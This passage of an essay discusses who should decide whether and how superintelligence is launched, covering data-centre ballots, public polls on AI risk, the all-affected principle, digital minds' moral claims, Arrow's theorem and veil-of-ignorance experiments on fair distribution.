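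On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on local measures about data centres. *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) cites Ballotpedia's finding that voters sided with limits or opposition in 40 of 41 contests. The successful measures included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Some others required voter approval for any project using more than a certain amount of land, electricity or water.

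The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of about 940 people, which rejected its measure by 325 votes to 105. The measure would have required independent reviews and public hearings for many kinds of large development, and it would not have affected the data centre already under construction, so the result was not simply a vote for data centres. The mayor argued that the requirements would be too expensive for such a small city.

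Harwood's experience also shows how hard it is to get meaningful consent. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* that the mayor signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer, Applied Digital, in July 2025. According to Michael Swartz, who led the campaign for the measure, residents learned of the project only about three weeks before construction began that September. The company says it holds many more public meetings than the law requires. If Swartz is right, residents had little time to ask for better terms or refuse the project.

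Opponents also doubt that local people get a fair return. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over electricity bills and pollution, and says that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour. In Texas, taxpayers who live next to data centres are helping to pay for them through a sales tax exemption. The exemption has a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion, according to research cited by Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

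Local votes have a clear advantage over a national majority because they give the decision to the people who bear most of the burden. But if every town can refuse, the rest of the country may lose something it values far more than the neighbours value their peace and quiet. The developer may also move to a poorer town with less power to resist. Towns could instead name the payment and conditions they would accept, and the developer could build where the terms were best. This would compensate the neighbours and get their consent, although poor towns would probably ask for the least. None of these solutions carries over easily to superintelligence, because a launch would endanger the towns that voted against it as much as those that voted for it.

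### How much risk would the public accept?

Recent polls show that many Americans are worried about AI and would give something up to make it safer. In a Politico poll conducted by Public First from September 13 to 15, 2026, 43 percent found it acceptable for the United States to fall behind other countries if that made AI safer, while 37 percent would take the risk to lead. In the same poll, 48 percent supported a pause in developing more advanced systems, and 31 percent wanted development to continue because of its benefits. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported these figures in a Chinese-language article, *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026).

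In the same poll, 17 percent thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, and another 46 percent called the risk large or moderate. Two Anthropic employees had publicly put that risk at 10 percent within ten years that week, which may have made people more fearful. But other polls from the same month also found widespread concern. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

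It is hard to tell how strongly people hold these worries. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters. In it, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some may feel they can't do anything about the risk, and others may not really believe the answer they gave.

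These answers don't establish an acceptable level of risk. Someone who supports a pause might accept a 0.1 percent chance of extinction, or 5 percent if a launch would cure cancer. Companies don't always specify a level either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one company's safety framework for setting no explicit risk tolerance, and recommends that the company state the most risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity of harm.

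Safety regulators in other industries limit how much risk people can be exposed to. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public who have an industrial risk imposed on them. It also treats a yearly chance above 1 in 5,000 of an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable. If launching an advanced AI had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, each person would face as much risk as they would from 100 years at the individual limit, and 8.2 billion people could die rather than 50. People might reasonably accept more risk from a technology that could cure most diseases than from a chemical plant, but its developers would need a very strong argument for exceeding these limits by so much.

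## Who counts as a party, and who chooses the rule?

How much risk a vote would permit depends on who may vote. Suppose 60 percent of Americans and 30 percent of everyone else want to launch superintelligence next year. Under majority rule, the launch passes if only Americans vote but fails if the whole world votes, because only about 31 percent of all people support it. Membership also matters for equal division. The same $7 trillion fund could be worth $20,600 per person if split among Americans, or $850 per person if split among everyone alive.

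### Everyone affected

A common answer is the all-affected principle. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) defines it as the idea that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, and traces it to a maxim of Roman law. The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could extend voting rights across borders. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that people in his country should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

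Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, imagines that the American government plans a nuclear test and holds a referendum on where to do it. Fallout from a test in Nevada would harm only Americans, and fallout from one near the border would harm only Mexicans. Americans vote overwhelmingly for the border. Giving Mexicans a vote would not be enough to protect them. If all 340 million Americans chose the border and all 130 million Mexicans chose Nevada, the border would still win with 72 percent.

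*The All Affected Principle* (Angell and Huseby 2020) defends giving people more votes the more a decision affects them. A Mexican vote would have to count for more than 2.6 American votes to change this result. But somebody would have to measure the stakes, which is hard when people stand to lose different things, as old and young people do in a vote on the launch date.

The political theorist Frederick Whelan objected that the principle is circular. Before the affected people can vote, somebody has to decide who they are. If that decision must also be democratic, the people it affects should make it, and somebody has to identify them first. Who is affected can also depend on the result of the vote, as with the nuclear test. The philosopher Robert Goodin would give a vote to everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would usually mean everyone in the world. *Democracy and the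 All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but argues that the principle then can't draw boundaries between groups of voters, which was its original purpose.

Arrhenius replies that nobody needs to vote on who is affected, because that depends on a decision's consequences and people's interests, and we can investigate both. He treats the principle as an ideal for judging voting systems, not a procedure to follow before every vote. This answers the charge that the principle is logically impossible. But honest people could agree on every consequence of superintelligence and still disagree about interests. For example, some might think a world run by machines would harm them by offending God, even if it made them richer.

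These difficulties arise when the parties divide income or choose where to build data centres. A launch that could kill everyone raises few of them because, on any plausible theory of interests, it affects everyone alive.

Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, doubts that any general principle can settle who should vote. For example, a rejected suitor may be deeply affected by someone's choice of husband but should have no say in it. She thinks decision-makers should usually consider the interests of the people they affect, which is different from giving those people a vote. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* goes further and rejects five possible justifications for the principle, including self-government and the protection of people's interests. Neither argument implies that a few countries may endanger the rest, because people can have a right not to be exposed to a danger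 without having a right to vote on it.

### Minds that can copy themselves

A vote of all living people would leave out AI systems, and some future systems might have interests that matter morally. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers what would happen if such systems existed, and uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being from the same resources than any human could.

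They describe several ways to create one. A digital mind could think thousands of times faster than a person and fit thousands of years of experience into one year. It might also enjoy pleasures that never became boring. Evolution probably made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances to reproduce, while no single meal can improve them nearly as much. Engineers would not have to copy that imbalance in a digital mind.

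In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If a month of life is equally good for each of them, the energy does 120 times as much good when used for the digital minds. Maximising total good would therefore mean giving all the energy to the digital minds. Each mind might eventually have enough, but any further energy could then support more copies.

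Equal treatment would also be difficult. Suppose a fund pays 8.2 billion people $5,000 a year each. If 820 billion digital minds join on equal terms, the payment falls to about $50, which might support a digital mind but not a human. Humans would also have only 1 percent of the votes, so they couldn't protect their income or property by voting. A million digital minds that doubled every month would outnumber humans within 14 months.

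*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom don't clearly distinguish between one digital mind outweighing a human and many of them doing so together. This matters for the choice of rule because one mind with an enormous capacity for joy could dominate a utilitarian sum but would have only one vote, while billions of copies with ordinary feelings could dominate both the sum and an election.

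Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. A utilitarian would lose almost nothing by this, and they think ordinary people might find it at least 90 percent as good as having everything. The 90 percent figure requires extraordinary growth. If the economy were a thousand times larger than today's, a 0.01 percent share would leave humans with a tenth of what they have now. With the satiable values used earlier, where r times today's wealth fulfils r/(r + 1) of a person's wants, the economy would have to be 90,000 times larger than today's for that share to fulfil 90 percent of human wants.

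The digital minds would also have to keep to the deal once they were in the majority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest, among other rules, that anyone who copies themselves should share their vote with the copies. This would stop people from winning elections by copying themselves. They test such rules by asking whether we would accept them for humans. If people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes, we would surely limit how many babies they made. A shared vote would be harder to justify after the copies had lived separate lives for 30 years and come to disagree.

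They also suggest creating digital minds that want to uphold the agreement. It may be wrong to engineer someone's consent, but programmers have to give a new mind some preferences, and they might as well choose ones with good results. But if digital minds can vote, whoever designs them can determine the outcome. Existing parties would therefore first have to agree on how many to create and with what preferences. Full cooperation would also help protect the minds. Bostrom and colleagues warn that countries with rules against mistreating digital workers could lose business to countries without such rules, and a binding agreement would prevent this.

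### Should the welfare of present models count?

AI companies already disagree about their current models. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end a conversation with a persistently abusive user. It said the feature was for rare, extreme cases and that most users would never notice it. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The feature makes sense as a precaution, since it inconveniences users very little and could prevent harm if the models can suffer.

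Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, sees no evidence that today's AIs are conscious. In an essay published the same month, he called work on their welfare premature and dangerous. He worries that people will come to believe AIs are conscious and campaign for their rights. He also opposes designing AIs with motivations and goals of their own.

Suleyman's worry about AIs with goals of their own is reasonable whether or not models can suffer, but it is mainly a reason not to build models that make claims for themselves. A company can let a model leave an abusive conversation without building one that makes such claims, although some users may take this as a sign that it has feelings. The worry is also no reason to think that models' suffering, if it exists, is unimportant. His view of consciousness is harder to test, because models learn from human writing and could describe feelings without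 having any. Neither side proposes giving present models a vote or a share of income. Valentini's distinction suggests that someone could support protecting models without treating them as parties.

### A vote that goes in a circle

People who agree on who counts as a party may still disagree about the rule. Suppose three equally large groups of voters must choose whether to divide income from AI equally, by need or by contribution.

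| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor countries | Need | Equal shares | Contribution |
| Middle-income countries | Equal shares | Contribution | Need |
| Leading AI countries | Contribution | Need | Equal shares |

The middle-income countries make some of the chips, so they would get more if the gains were divided according to contribution rather than need. The leading countries would rather help the poor than pay people who are already comfortable.

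Need beats equal shares, equal shares beat contribution, and contribution beats need, each by two groups to one. Whichever rule the voters choose, two thirds of them would prefer a different one. If they hold two votes in a row, the option left out of the first vote always wins the second. Whoever sets the order of voting can therefore choose the result without lying.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules can't escape this problem without giving up something else. His theorem covers any finite group of at least two voters with at least three options. Each voter ranks all the options consistently, possibly with ties, and a rule turns these rankings into an overall one. Arrow's theorem, in its standard form, shows that no rule can meet all five of these conditions:

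- **Unrestricted domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Collective rationality:** the overall ranking is complete and never goes in a circle.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every voter prefers one option to another, the overall ranking puts it higher.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
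- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no single voter whose strict preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails the condition of collective rationality. A points system avoids circles but violates independence. If each group gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, all three rules tie at three points. If the middle-income countries then move contribution to last place, need rises to four points and equal shares stay at three. Need now wins, although no group has changed how it ranks need against equal shares.

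Arrow's theorem still allows some votes to produce a clear winner. If poor countries had 60 percent of the voters, for example, division by need would beat both alternatives. Admitting or excluding voters can therefore create or remove a circle. But honest voting can't remove a circle, because the theorem already assumes that the rule uses people's true rankings.

### Ways around the theorem

One solution is to ask how strongly each group prefers each rule. For example, each group could score its favourite rule at 100 and its least favourite at zero.

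| Group | Equal shares | Need | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor countries | 40 | 100 | 0 |
| Middle-income countries | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Leading AI countries | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 140 | 130 | 160 |

Contribution wins. But a poor person may gain much more from the right rule than a rich person does, and if we double the poor countries' scores to reflect that, need wins with 230. So the parties would have to agree on how to compare one group's gain with another's, which they already disputed when they compared bargaining rules.

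A lottery would avoid the comparison. If each group has an equal chance of choosing the rule, the expected scores are about 47 for the poor countries, 53 for the middle-income countries and 43 for the leading ones, and no group has a reason to misreport its favourite. But a lottery can't select a compromise that is nobody's favourite, even if the compromise would score 70 with every group and they would all prefer it to the lottery. The parties would also have to decide whether each group or each person should have an equal chance. And if they drew lots for a launch date, the most reckless group might win, and nobody could correct the result.

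Bostrom proposed another method, the moral parliament, in 2009, based on work with the philosopher Toby Ord. In this method, a person who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability of being correct. The delegates bargain over many issues and trade votes. They act as if an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. This rule is meant to stop a theory with 51 percent of the seats from winning everything, because it gives even a majority a reason to compromise.

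This works best when delegates for different theories care about different things. Delegates who care mostly about need might accept a later launch in return for more money for the poor. With only the three income rules to vote on, there may be nothing to trade. Suppose 40 delegates support need, 35 support equal shares and 25 support contribution, with the same rankings as the three groups. Majority votes between pairs of rules then produce the same cycle. One person can decide how likely each theory is to be right, but countries would disagree about that, and so about how many seats each theory should have.

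Deliberation could help by changing the rankings. Suppose the leading countries in the example come to see equal shares as a compromise between contribution and need, and so rank need last. Equal shares then beat both alternatives by two groups to one. More generally, majority voting has a stable winner if everyone can place the options on the same line and prefers those nearer to their own favourite, even if they disagree about which option is best.

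The political theorist Christian List and colleagues reported in 2013 that people's rankings moved closer to this pattern after organised discussions called deliberative polls. The change was larger on issues that had received less public attention. Dividing the income from superintelligence would receive much public attention, so discussion might do less to prevent circles there.

### Choosing how to choose

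The parties can't avoid the dispute by voting on a procedure. Each of the three possible voting orders produces a different winner. If the groups foresee this, they will rank the orders just as they rank the income rules, and a majority vote on the order will produce the same cycle. The same can happen when they choose among a lottery, a parliament and a sum of scores, or choose a procedure for making that choice.

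Arrhenius's reply to Whelan also applies here. A vote doesn't make a procedure fair, so people can look for good arguments instead of holding an endless series of elections. But parties who still disagree after hearing the arguments need some way to act. They could keep the existing procedure until enough of them agree to replace it, though that favours whoever benefits from it now. A more promising approach is to adopt one procedure for a long series of decisions before any party knows which ones will go its way. This works less well for a single launch or a permanent division of resources, because each party can predict how the procedure would affect it.

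### Evidence that people can agree

Experiments suggest that people often agree on a principle if they don't know how it will affect them. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, report 98 experiments with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. The students studied four principles:

- make the lowest income as high as possible, as Rawls proposed
- make the average income as high as possible, as Harsanyi's argument implies
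- make the average as high as possible, but guarantee a minimum
- make the average as high as possible, but limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

In the basic version, a group discussed the principles and tried to choose one unanimously by secret ballot. The chosen principle determined the set of incomes, and each student drew one at random as payment. If the group failed to agree, the experimenters picked a set of incomes at random.

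Of the 83 groups that needed a unanimous decision, 76 reached one. All seven failures were in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly ended discussions after five minutes. About 78 percent of all groups chose a high average with a guaranteed minimum. Ten groups chose the highest average alone, and only one of 81 chose Rawls's principle. Students worried about people starving but also wanted to reward work. One student hoped to become rich, but not while knowing that others were going hungry.

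The students' backgrounds didn't predict what their groups chose, even though Poland was under communist rule and the Polish and North American students had quite different attitudes. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), an earlier report from the same research, found only one weak link with attitudes to risk. People who were more willing to gamble supported Rawls's principle slightly more, whereas one would expect them to support it less if caution were the main reason to choose it.

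Agreeing on a guaranteed minimum did not settle how large it should be. The average minimum was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year at the three North American universities, but $19,700 in Warsaw. Among the groups at the University of Maryland, the standard deviation was $3,900. The students could settle the figure in a friendly discussion with little money at stake. Countries would find it harder, because most of their dispute over income from AI could become a dispute over that one number. The experimenters had already decided who belonged to each group, which principles were on the list and what voting procedure the group would use.

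Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested a similar idea with an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant harvested trees alongside three other players, all computer programs, and the four had fields of different quality. The participant chose whether the assistant should help the players with the worst fields or maximise the total harvest by helping those with the best. Some participants knew which field they had, and others chose behind a veil of ignorance.

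In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off. Their odds of doing so were 2.2 to 9.3 times those of people who knew their position. The effect was not statistically significant in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". The wording of the descriptions may therefore explain part of the effect in the other four.

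The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked how they would choose in another round. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66 percent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 percent of those who had known their position. This gives some reason to hope that parties will stand by a principle after learning whom it favours, but the new round was hypothetical, and the largest harvesting bonus was £1.50.

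Weidinger and colleagues think concern for fairness explains the results better than caution does. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for 51 percent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 percent. But people gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. In the fourth study, people behind the veil were more likely to help the worst-off even when they knew the other players were bots, which concern for fairness to other people doesn't easily explain.

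These results don't contradict Frohlich and Oppenheimer's, because participants in the newer studies couldn't choose the earlier groups' favourite, a guaranteed minimum combined with a high total. They also chose alone, so the studies show that a veil can change individual choices, but not that people with different views would agree on a choice. In *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (PsyPost, 2023), the researchers said that the question of how to choose values for AI fairly is "still left open", and that they wanted the experiment repeated in more regions and cultures.

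They also suggest testing mixed principles and games in which one player owns the AI. Ownership would make the test more realistic, because a company that had built a superintelligence would know its position before choosing a principle.
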